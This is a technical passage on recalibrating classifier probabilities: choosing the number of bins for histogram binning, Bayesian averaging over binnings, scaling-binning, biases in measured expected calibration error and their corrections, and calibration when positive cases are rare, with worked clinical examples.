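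The last assumption matters most for deep networks, because their scores are often crowded near 1. The true rate then has to change a lot over the few cases with low scores, which makes $K$ large. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, 750 of the scores were above 0.9, and ten equal-mass bins had a total loss of 0.0039. Twenty bins would reduce the loss to about 0.0027, because they split the very wide first bin in two. The cube root of 1,000 is ten, but the constant in front of $n^{1/3}$ is well above 1 here. The rule gives how fast the number of bins should grow with the data, but the analyst must know the constant to calculate the number itself.

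If no such $K$ exists, Sun and colleagues prove only that the sharpness loss is at most $2/B$. The number of bins that balances $B/n$ against $1/B$ grows with the square root of $n$ instead.

Their theorem also requires a large calibration set. With the constant they say is sufficient, it would need about 128,000 cases for ten bins and a 10% chance of failure. For smaller sets, the support for the rule comes from simulation.

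In the simulation, each case has one measurement $x$, drawn from a bell curve centred at 2 for positive cases and at −2 for negative ones. The two classes are equally common. The classifier's score is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the correct probability is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, so the classifier is badly underconfident. At $x = 1$, the score is 0.73 and the correct probability is 0.98. Sun and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set from 100 to 10 million cases and the number of bins from 6 to 1,000.

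The calibration loss grew as $B^{0.93}/n^{0.97}$, close to the predicted $B/n$. The sharpness loss fell as $B^{-1.75}$, slightly more slowly than the predicted $B^{-2}$. The best number of bins grew as the cube root of $n$, and the total loss changed little near it. For the evenly spread scores above, any number of bins from 7 to 15 also keeps the total loss within about 15% of its minimum.

The simulation is an easy case, though. The true rate is a smooth function of the score, the classes are balanced, and multiplying the logit by 4 would correct the classifier perfectly without any bins.

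### Two suggestions compared

Gupta and Ramdas also suggest bin counts, which they read off a plot of their bound with $\alpha = 0.1$. They call the choice subjective. The table compares their suggestions with the cube root of $n$, taking the constant as 1, and gives the bound for each.

| Calibration cases | Bins: cube root | Bound | Bins: Gupta and Ramdas | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.11 |
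| 5,000 | 17 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 27 | 0.07 | 22 | 0.06 |

The suggested bin counts differ because Gupta and Ramdas want to limit the error in the worst bin, even at some loss of sharpness. The cube-root rule instead minimises the total squared loss over all cases, which allows a larger error in an occasional bin. For the 1,000 evenly spread scores, using five bins instead of ten would raise the expected Brier score by 0.0017. The suggestions differ by a factor of two with 1,000 calibration cases but are closer with 20,000, at 27 bins for the cube-root rule and 22 for Gupta and Ramdas.

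By the cube-root rule, the software defaults of 10, 15 and 20 bins suit calibration sets of about 1,000, 3,400 and 8,000 cases. For 200 cases, the rule gives about six bins. An analyst with extra labeled cases can also try several bin counts and compare their Brier scores, which include both losses, on cases not used in the fit.

### Averaging over several binnings

Another option is to use many bin counts at once. Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini, Gregory Cooper and Milos Hauskrecht proposed this in 2015 under the name Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ). The method builds several sets of equal-mass bins with different counts and outputs a weighted average of their values:

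$$\hat{p}(s) = \sum_B w_B\, \hat{p}_B(s)$$

Here $\hat{p}_B(s)$ is the corrected probability for score $s$ with $B$ bins, and the weights $w_B$ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to the probability of the calibration labels under that set of bins, multiplied by any prior preference for it. The true rates in the bins are unknown, so the calculation averages over all possible rates. This average penalises unnecessary bins. Extra bins can match the labels more closely, but they add unknown rates, and most values of those rates would fit the labels badly.

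The calculation is simple if every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. This is a simplified version of BBQ, which uses a somewhat different prior. A bin with $k$ positive labels out of $m$ then contributes a factor of

$$\frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!}$$

In the earlier example, the analyst divided 12 emails into three bins of four, which contained one, two and three spam emails. Multiplying the factors for the three bins gives 1/12,000. Putting all 12 emails in one bin, with six spam emails, gives 1/12,012. The labels are almost equally likely under the two options, so each option gets a weight of about one half. For a new email with a score of 0.92, the estimate is 0.67 with three bins and 0.50 with one. The prior lowers the three-bin estimate from 0.75 to 0.67. The average of the two estimates is 0.58.

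With 120 emails in the same proportions, the three-bin version gets about 1,700 times as much weight as the single-bin version, and the corrected probability rises to 0.74. The weights shift towards more bins as the evidence for them grows, so the analyst does not have to choose the number of bins.

The result still depends on the prior and on the bin counts the method considers. Sun and colleagues object that the priors are often hard to verify. This objection is most serious for small calibration sets. With the 12 emails, a standard prior that favours rates near 0 and 1 would reduce the weight of the three-bin version from 50% to 39%. With 120 emails, the three-bin version would get most of the weight under either prior.

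### Fitting a curve before binning

Histogram binning needs many labels because individual labels vary so much. Each is 0 or 1, even if the true rate in the bin is 0.8. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, reduce this variation with a hybrid method called scaling-binning, which has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve with few parameters, such as Platt scaling, to the scores and labels.
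2. Place equal-mass bin edges on the outputs of the curve.
3. Set the value of each bin to the average of the curve's outputs in that bin, instead of the average of the labels.

Suppose a bin has 20 cases, and the curve's outputs for them are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85. The average of these outputs has a standard error of about 0.006, compared with 0.09 for the average of the 20 labels. The curve also has some chance error, but it has only a few parameters, and all the calibration cases help determine them.

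Kumar and colleagues bin the curve's outputs instead of using the curve directly because the full calibration error of a continuous curve cannot be measured from a finite test set. A recalibrator with a limited number of possible outputs avoids this problem.

Scaling-binning needs less data than histogram binning, and the difference grows with the number of bins. Ignoring constants and logarithms, histogram binning needs about $B/\varepsilon^2$ cases to reach a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the miscalibration term in the Brier score), while scaling-binning needs about $B + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 bins and an error of 0.05, the formulas give 40,000 cases for histogram binning and 500 for scaling-binning. In a simulation with 2,000 calibration cases where the fitted curve had the right form, going from 5 to 20 bins made the squared error of histogram binning 3.7 times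 larger but hardly changed that of scaling-binning.

Kumar and colleagues then tested both methods on VGG16, a 16-layer image network, using 1,000 calibration images. In one test, they recalibrated each class separately on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. Among settings with a calibration error of at most 0.02, scaling-binning also reached a 9% lower Brier score because it could use more bins.

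On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated only the highest score for each image. Scaling-binning had nearly five times lower error than histogram binning with 100 bins, and it also had lower error with ten. With one or five bins, the two methods were about equal. In the same test on CIFAR-10, histogram binning did better with few bins, and scaling-binning was ahead only with more than about 30. They suggest that there was little to correct because the network's accuracy was already above 93%, and they advise trying both methods.

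The largest gains come from settings unfavourable to histogram binning. Dividing 1,000 images among 100 bins leaves ten labels for estimating each bin's probability, whereas the cube-root rule would use about ten bins for the same images. Kumar and colleagues also drew the calibration images from the full test collection, so the test images included them. They repeated the sampling 100 times because results from a single split depended heavily on which images they drew.

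### When the fitted curve is wrong

With enough data, scaling-binning is guaranteed to have a squared calibration error of at most twice that of the best curve of the chosen form, plus $\varepsilon^2$. If the best curve has a calibration error of 0.05, the guaranteed upper limit on calibration error can't fall below about 0.07, however many labels the analyst collects.

*Distribution-free binary classification* raises this objection and proves that no assumption-free guarantee can resolve it. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and similar methods always give different scores different probabilities. For any such method, there are distributions on which its error does not shrink to zero as the data grow, because continuous scores almost never repeat and the calibration set therefore has at most one label per score. If the labels look like coin flips, the true rate could be 0.5 at every score,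 or it could be 0 at some scores and 1 at others in a pattern too fine for the data to show. A guarantee that covers both possibilities and has a 10% chance of failure must allow an error of at least 0.2. Histogram binning avoids this limit because it estimates only the average rate in each bin, for which it has many labels.

Real networks are unlikely to have such erratic rates. Binning can even reduce small local errors in the curve, because they partly cancel within a bin. When Kumar and colleagues added random deviations of 0.02 to the true rates in a simulation, scaling-binning with ten bins and 3,000 cases had about a fifth of the squared calibration error of the curve alone.

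A more practical concern is a curve that is too high or too low throughout a bin. Suppose the curve gives about 0.90 in a bin where the true rate is 0.80. Scaling-binning would output about 0.90 however many labels the bin contains, because it never averages them. Histogram binning does average them, so its output would approach 0.80 as the number of labels grows. Its expected squared error falls below the curve's once the bin has more than $0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.1^2 = 16$ labels. If the curve were off by only 0.02, histogram binning would need more than 400 labels to do better.

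The credit card records show such a crossover. Gupta and Ramdas compared the two methods with ten bins, changing only whether each bin averaged the labels or the curve's outputs. With 1,000 calibration cases, scaling-binning was better. With 3,000, it was competitive except at small error limits, and with 7,000, histogram binning was better. The curve was fitted on 5,000 separate records, which gave scaling-binning an advantage. But when they reduced these to 1,000 and used another 1,000 for binning, scaling-binning still did well.

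## How the number of bins changes the measured calibration error

Checking a recalibrated network on test data usually means estimating its ECE, which also requires bins. These evaluation bins are separate from the calibration bins that determine the probabilities users receive, so changing the evaluation bins affects only the reported error. The check also needs cases that were not used for calibration, because histogram binning sets each bin's value to the frequency observed in that bin of the calibration set. Its ECE on that set is therefore exactly zero if the evaluation bins match the calibration bins.

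Chance variation in the labels can make binned ECE too high, and errors of opposite sign that cancel within a bin can make it too low. Adding evaluation bins increases the noise in each bin but reduces the cancellation.

### Noise makes the estimate too high

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 test cases scores very close to 0.8, and the analyst sorts them into ten equal-mass bins. Each bin holds 100 cases, so its observed frequency has a standard error of 0.04. By chance, that frequency differs from the bin's mean score by about 0.8 standard errors on average, so the measured ECE is about 0.03, although the true value is zero. With 100 bins of ten cases each, the measured ECE is about 0.10.

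In general, for $n$ cases with scores near $p$ in $B$ equal-mass bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,B}{\pi n}}$$

as long as the bins aren't too small. The table compares this model with an overconfident one that gives the same scores when the true rate is 0.75.

| Evaluation bins | Cases per bin | Measured ECE, calibrated (true value 0) | Measured ECE, overconfident (true value 0.05) |
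|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.320 | 0.350 |

With ten bins, noise adds 0.032 for the calibrated model but only 0.005 for the overconfident one, because it rarely reverses the sign of a real gap of 0.05. A recalibrator that removed the whole error would therefore appear to reduce it only from 0.055 to 0.032. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) also found, in simulations based on real image networks, that the binned estimate exaggerated the error more when the true error was smaller.

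A larger test set makes the measured calibration error more accurate only if the number of cases per bin grows too. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the measured error otherwise cannot fall below a "noise floor". With evenly spread scores and ten cases per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has a root-mean-square gap of about 0.13 between predicted and observed rates, however many cases there are in total.

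For 10,000 test images and 15 bins, the formula gives at most 0.015, or 1.5%. Noise therefore accounts for very little of the 16.53% ECE that Guo and colleagues measured for their ResNet, but it matters when the ECEs of two recalibrators differ by one percentage point.

### Cancellation makes the estimate too low

Suppose half the cases in a bin have scores near 0.75 and a true rate of 0.65, while the other half have scores near 0.85 and a true rate of 0.95. Every score is off by 0.10. The average score and the average rate are both 0.80, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.80 would reveal the full error.

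Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from noise, binning can never make the error look larger:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{binned}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{true}}$$

With a fixed set of bins and unlimited test data, the measured calibration error is a lower bound on the true error. Binning averages the errors within each bin, and the size of an average error is never larger than the average size of the errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues showed that the two are equal only if the errors within each bin all have the same sign. Dividing existing bins into smaller ones can raise the lower bound but never lower it.

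For any set of bins chosen in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a model whose binned calibration error is zero but whose true calibration error is at least 0.49. Its scores all lie in a narrow range around 0.5. If the average score in a bin is 0.5, the event always happens for the lower half of the scores in that bin and never for the upper half. The observed frequency in the bin therefore matches the average score, even though every score is off by about 0.5.

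Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a VGG16 network on ImageNet. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate its top scores with Platt scaling, 5,000 to place equal-mass evaluation bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The root-mean-square error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and significantly higher with more bins. They concluded that the true error was at least twice as large as the 15-bin estimate. ECE on ImageNet also rose with the number of bins, for both equal-mass and equal-width bins. For a CIFAR-10 network, the ECE results were inconclusive because the error was small and the test set had only 8,000 images.

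Noise could account for part of an increase in measured calibration error when more bins are used. On 25,000 images, it could raise a measured error of 0.02 with 15 bins to at most about 0.035 with 100 bins. If the measured error doubled at 100 bins, some of the increase would therefore have to be real error that the wider bins had hidden, but with several hundred bins, noise alone could double it.

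Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved that the estimated calibration error approaches the true error as the bins get narrower, provided that the true rate changes smoothly with the score and the number of cases in each bin keeps growing. A single test set has a fixed number of cases, so narrower bins hold fewer cases on average, and an analyst has to accept some error from the width of the bins and some from the small number of cases in each.

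### Why the error of histogram binning is easier to measure

Errors can cancel only when an evaluation bin contains different scores. Histogram binning outputs only a few distinct values, so an analyst can group the test cases by output value and compare each value with the observed frequency. Each group then contains only one score, so errors can't cancel within it. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling give nearly every case a different score, so the analyst has to group different scores together to estimate the observed frequencies.

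*Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-Based Binning* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2020) plots the top-label ECE of a CIFAR-100 network against the number of evaluation bins, using 5,000 test images. The measured ECE changed with the number of bins for the raw scores and for temperature scaling, but stayed flat for histogram binning. The ECE estimate for histogram binning can also converge to the true value as the test set grows.

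The advantage applies only to cancellation. If a recalibrator has 15 output values, all near 0.8, sampling noise still adds about 0.017 to the ECE on 5,000 test cases. Each output value must also have its own evaluation bin. Software that splits tied scores to make equal-mass bins would add noise, and very wide bins could merge two output values.

Renormalising the probabilities after one-vs-rest binning makes the ECE depend on the evaluation bins again, because almost every case then gets its own set of probabilities. Patel and colleagues therefore omit this step and treat each class's probability separately.

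Patel and colleagues also measured the top-label ECE of a temperature-scaled ImageNet network in five ways, using the same predictions each time. Four types of evaluation bins, with 100 bins each, gave 0.044 or 0.045. A kernel density estimate, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve, gave 0.068. Their own binning method had an ECE of 0.020 under all five measurements.

### Subtracting the noise

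The size of the noise is predictable, so an analyst can subtract it. Meteorologists published a debiased estimator of this kind in 2012. It works with the squared calibration error:

$$\hat{E}^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\big(\mathrm{score}(B_m) - \mathrm{freq}(B_m)\big)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{freq}(B_m)\,(1-\mathrm{freq}(B_m))}{|B_m| - 1}\right]$$

The last term estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap. For a bin with 100 cases, an average score of 0.80 and 74 positive cases, the squared gap is 0.0036 and the correction is 0.0019. The remainder is 0.0017, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.06. With 78 positive cases, the result would be negative. Negative values have to stay in the sum because they offset bins where chance made the gap too large. The total can also be negative, which means the test detected no error beyond the noise.

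Kumar and colleagues proved that the debiased estimator needs far fewer test cases than the uncorrected one. To estimate the squared error $E^2$ of a recalibrator with $B$ output values to within half its true size, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of cases proportional to $B/E^2$, and the debiased one needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{B}/E^2$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 output values, the debiased estimator needs about a tenth as many cases if the constants are similar. It needs fewer because the errors left after the correction are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they partly cancel when summed.

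The estimator can also affect how many bins are used for recalibration. In a CIFAR-10 test, Kumar and colleagues looked for a recalibrated model with an error below 1.5%, allowing for uncertainty in the measurement. They could use 100 bins per class with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the uncorrected one, which resulted in a 13% higher Brier score.

No such simple formula exists for ECE, because it uses absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues simulate new frequencies around the observed ones, measure how much this added noise raises the ECE, and subtract the increase. In their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, this correction brought estimates from small samples closer to the value for the full test set. However, it removes only part of the noise when a model is well calibrated. For the calibrated model in the table, it would lower the expected ECE with ten bins from 0.032 to about 0.019,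 rather than to zero.

Neither correction can recover errors that cancelled within a bin. Debiasing with 15 bins gives a better estimate of the 15-bin error, which may still be well below the true error.

### Letting the test data choose the bins

Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of evaluation bins with a method they call the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one bin at a time until a bin with higher scores has a lower observed frequency than the bin before it. The estimate uses the last bin count before this reversal. They reason that accuracy should not fall as the score rises, so a reversal is probably noise. For the calibrated model in the table, the two starting bins would be in the wrong order about half the time, and the sweep would then use a single bin.

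To test the sweep against a known true error, Roelofs and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image networks, drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each fit, and compared the estimates with the exact error of the fitted curves. The sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins, and its advantage was greatest on small test sets. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Every binned estimator was less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins.

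The choice of estimator also affected which recalibrator looked best. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression on each of the ten networks. The best method according to standard ECE matched the best according to the fitted curves for three networks, while the sweep's matched for seven. These tests favour the sweep somewhat, because it is built on the assumption that accuracy rises with the score, and all the fitted curves do rise. If a network's true accuracy falls over some range of scores, the sweep could treat that real error as noise and stop too early.

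Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, instead choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They show that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a recalibrator to the test set and measuring how far it moves the scores. This recalibrator overfits the test labels if it has too many bins and cannot follow the true calibration curve if it has too few. They therefore fit it on part of the test set with different numbers of bins and keep the number that best predicts the remaining labels. Other recalibrators fitted to the test set can also be used to measure calibration error. In their experiments, Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually came closer to the true calibration curve than a standard binned diagram.

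### Smooth ECE and other measures without bins

Hard bin edges can also change the measured error by separating nearly equal scores. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.501 to every positive case and 0.499 to every negative one. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups, so the ECE is 0.499. Fifteen equal-width bins have no edge there, and if the classes are equally common, the ECE is zero. The true ECE is 0.499, but it would also drop to zero if every score moved by 0.001 to exactly 0.5. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives such jumps as a reason ECE is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

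Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, avoids hard bin edges. *V-ECE* (2026) describes how to compute it. For each test case, the program subtracts the score from the label and places the difference at the score's position on a grid of 1,024 points between 0 and 1. It then spreads each difference over nearby points with a bell-shaped curve, reflecting anything that falls below 0 or above 1. Differences of opposite sign at nearby scores mostly cancel during this smoothing. Smooth ECE is the total size of the smoothed differences.

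The width of the curve, or bandwidth, plays the same role as the width of a bin. According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), kernel estimators in general replace the choice of bins with a choice of bandwidth. Smooth ECE, however, sets the bandwidth automatically. According to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), the bandwidth is proportional to the calibration error, so a model with a larger error gets more smoothing. If the bandwidth equals the resulting error, the model with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 has a smooth ECE of about 0.02.

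Smooth ECE sets its bandwidth automatically, which removes an arbitrary choice, but it still averages over neighbouring scores and can hide errors that alternate in sign within a short range. Like ordinary ECE, it does not measure sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this omission made histogram binning and isotonic regression harder to compare on smooth ECE plots.

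Other kernel estimators can be much less accurate. Roelofs and colleagues tested one that sets the bandwidth by a fixed rule. Of all the estimators they tested, it had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for models with realistic errors.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use a measure that has no bins, bandwidth or other settings. They sort the test cases by score, keep a running total of label minus score, and divide it by the number of cases. Their measure is the difference between the highest and lowest points of this total. For the calibrated model with 1,000 scores near 0.8, it is typically about 0.02. Unlike ECE, it measures the largest net error over any range of scores. In the example where scores of 0.75 were too high and scores of 0.85 too low, it would be about 0.05, while the true ECE is 0.10.

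### The largest usable number of bins

Analysts sometimes only need to know whether a model is miscalibrated at all. For this purpose, *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of bins that still allows a reliable answer. The formula applies to models that predict a whole distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and not directly to classifiers.

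For each test case, the analyst calculates the probability that the model gave to a result at or below the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $N$ equal-width bins should hold about the same number of cases. The error $\varepsilon$ is the total absolute difference between the actual shares of cases in the bins and equal shares. With $n$ cases, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is about

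$$u = \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

Let $R$ be the total risk, meaning the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing an error of size $\varepsilon$. The best possible test has a total risk of about $2\Phi(-u/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2} \right\rfloor$$

For 10,000 cases, an error of 0.05 and a total risk of 0.1, the numerator is 625. $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645, so the denominator is 21.6 and the result is 28.9, which rounds down to 28 bins. With 20,000 cases, the limit rises to 115. For an error of 0.025 and 10,000 cases, it falls to one. A single bin cannot show any unevenness, so the test set is too small to detect an error of that size reliably.

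Kipnis recommends using as many bins as the limit allows, because wide bins can hide errors. In one example with 5,000 cases, the error oscillates 50 times as the predicted probability goes from 0 to 1. With 50 bins, each bin covers one complete oscillation, so the positive and negative errors cancel and the measured error is zero. The formula for the limit allows 303 bins, which are narrow enough to reveal almost all of the error.

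The formula relies on an approximation for large numbers of bins, so the limit of 28 is only a rough guide. There is no equally precise rule for classifiers, but Kumar and colleagues' result for the debiased estimator implies a similar one. If the required number of cases is proportional to $\sqrt{B}/E^2$, then the largest usable number of bins with $n$ cases is proportional to $n^2E^4$, although the constant is unknown.

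In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, with evenly spread scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a root-mean-square calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 test cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10% to be detectable.

### What makes two ECE values comparable

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different measured ECEs on the same test set with the same number of bins, because labels vary less when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. With 1,000 cases and ten equal-mass bins, a calibrated model has a measured ECE of about 0.007 if its scores are near 0.99 and about 0.032 if they are near 0.8. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore consider it unjustified to compare two models by raw ECE alone.

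One suggestion is to compare each measured expected calibration error (ECE) with the values a calibrated model would produce. A program draws scores at random from the test set and generates a label for each, as if the score were the true probability. It then computes the ECE and repeats the process many times. For 1,000 scores near 0.8, about 5% of these simulated values would be above 0.045 with ten bins, or above 0.11 with 100 bins. A measured ECE of 0.05 with ten bins is therefore evidence of miscalibration, while 0.10 with 100 bins is not.

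A report that gives an ECE should state:

- whether it measures top-label or class-wise calibration, which can differ greatly when classes are rare;
- whether it averages absolute or squared gaps, and whether it takes the square root;
- how it weights the bins, since Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' version uses each bin's width instead of its share of the cases;
- the number of evaluation bins and whether they are equal-width or equal-mass, or the bandwidth rule for a kernel estimate;
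- the number of test cases, and whether both models had the same ones;
- any correction for noise;
- whether the recalibrator outputs a few fixed values, and whether renormalisation changed them;
- the range of ECE values that a calibrated model with the same scores would produce.

When scores are not limited to a few values, reporting the ECE for several numbers of evaluation bins shows whether the number of bins changes which of two models has the lower ECE. If it does, the models can be compared by their Brier scores on the same test cases, since the Brier score doesn't require evaluation bins.

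## When positive cases are rare

A calibration set with thousands of cases can still contain very few positive ones. Suppose a hospital uses a network to screen for a disease that 1% of its patients have. Its calibration set has 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The table shows these patients sorted into ten equal-width bins.

| Score | Patients | With the disease | Bin value |
|---|---|---|---|
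| 0.0 to 0.1 | 9,840 | 55 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 80 | 11 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 30 | 8 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 16 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The lowest bin holds 98% of the patients and gives all of them a probability of 0.006. That is far too low for the 840 patients in it with scores between 0.04 and 0.1, because 45 of them (5.4%) have the disease. The highest bins have too few patients to estimate a rate reliably. If the true rate in the top bin is 0.93, there is about an 80% chance that all three of its patients have the disease, in which case the bin will output a probability of 1.

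Ten equal-mass bins hold 1,000 patients each. To include that many, the top bin must cover scores from about 0.04 to the highest, about 0.95. It contains 90 of the 100 positive cases, so every patient in it gets a probability of 0.09. A doctor who orders a follow-up test for probabilities above 0.10 would now test nobody. The raw scores put 160 patients above that cut-off, and 45 of them have the disease.

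The other nine bins share the remaining ten positive cases. Suppose six are in the ninth bin, two in the eighth and one each in the seventh and sixth. The five lowest bins then contain no positive cases, so half of all future patients would get a predicted probability of exactly 0. If even one of those patients is ill, the log loss is infinite.

If the network were already calibrated, the equal-mass bins would raise its expected Brier score by about 0.0014, mostly because they would remove two-thirds of the predictions' sharpness. The equal-width bins would raise it by only about 0.0004, despite the erratic values in their top bins.

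### Positive cases limit the precision

A bin with 1,000 cases sounds large, but at a true rate of 1% it has only about ten positive cases. The standard error is then 0.003, which is 31% of the rate itself. In general, the standard error relative to the rate $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{mp}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in the bin and $k = mp$ is the expected number of positive ones. The approximation holds when $p$ is small. A relative error of 20% takes about 25 positive cases per bin, and 10% takes about 100. The hospital's calibration set therefore has enough positive cases for one bin at 10% or four bins at 20%, and adding thousands of healthy patients would barely change this.

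These errors barely affect the Brier score, since an error of 0.003 adds only 0.00001 to it, but they matter for decisions with a low cut-off. With the charity's cut-off of about 4.5%, for example, an error of one percentage point could determine whether it sent a letter.

The distribution-free bound is of little use when positive cases are rare. For 10,000 calibration cases, ten bins and a 10% chance of failure, the formula from Gupta and Ramdas gives a bound of about 0.05, five times the base rate. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take more than 26 million cases.

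An exact binomial interval, which uses the number of positive cases observed, is much narrower at low rates. With a 99% interval for each of the ten bins, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is still at most 10%. The interval for the top bin runs from about 0.07 to 0.12. For the ninth bin, which has six positive cases, it runs from about 0.0015 to 0.016, a tenfold range. A bin with no positive cases could have a true rate of up to 0.005, so its value of 0 does not mean there is no risk.

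### A low ECE says little

If 1% of patients are positive, a model that outputs 0 for every patient has an ECE of 0.01, because its prediction differs from the base rate by 0.01. The model cannot distinguish positive patients from negative ones, even though its ECE would look excellent for an image classifier.

The ECE can also be low when the scores that matter most have large errors. In the example, 160 of the 10,000 patients have scores above 0.1. If all of those scores were off by 0.3, they would add only 0.0048 to the ECE. It makes more sense to measure calibration separately among cases near or above the cut-off, and to report how many of them are positive.

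Medical researchers often also report a calibration intercept, which is roughly the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. It is zero for a calibrated model and negative if the predicted risks are too high. A model that outputs 0.005 for everyone when the base rate is 0.01 has an ECE of only 0.005, but its intercept is 0.70, which means its predicted odds are about half what they should be.

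Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argue that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority-class cases. However, a low average score among patients who turn out to be ill does not by itself show miscalibration, because calibration is assessed by grouping patients by score, not by outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated network with the scores in the example would give its positive cases an average score of about 0.22.

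### How resampling shifts the probabilities

When positive cases are rare, many analysts rebalance the training data. Random undersampling removes negative cases, random oversampling duplicates positive ones, and SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates artificial positive ones. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts errors on positive cases more heavily in training. All four methods train the classifier as if positive cases were more common than they are, so its scores are usually too high for the patients it is used on.

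For undersampling, the size of the shift follows from Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be a patient's data and $\pi$ the base rate in training. The odds that the patient is ill are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such data occur among ill and healthy patients. Randomly removing healthy patients does not change how often such data occur among healthy patients, so the ratio stays the same. Alsulaimawi (2026) uses this classical result in a method for handling changing base rates, presented in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*.

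If the base rate in use is $\pi'$, only the second factor changes. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{w_1}{w_0} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad w_1 = \frac{\pi'}{\pi}, \quad w_0 = \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}$$

and solving for $p'$ gives the prior correction:

$$p' = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a model trained on balanced data outputs 0.9, and the base rate where it is used is 1%. Then $w_1$ is 0.02 and $w_0$ is 1.98, so the corrected probability is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 0.083. The odds change from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99. The correction subtracts the same amount, $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, from every logit. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it only multiplies the logits by a positive constant.

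The formula assumes that $p$ was calibrated for the training base rate, and it can magnify small errors. At a 1% base rate, scores of 0.985, 0.990 and 0.995 on balanced data become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.67. An error of half a percentage point, which would be negligible on the balanced data, here changes the corrected probability by 10 to 17 points.

The correction keeps the patients in the same order, so equal-mass bins hold the same patients before and after, and histogram binning gives the same result. The correction can still help with equal-width bins, which would otherwise group patients by inflated scores.

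### Tests on clinical data

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested resampling on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data rebalanced to equal classes by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The test data kept their original base rates.

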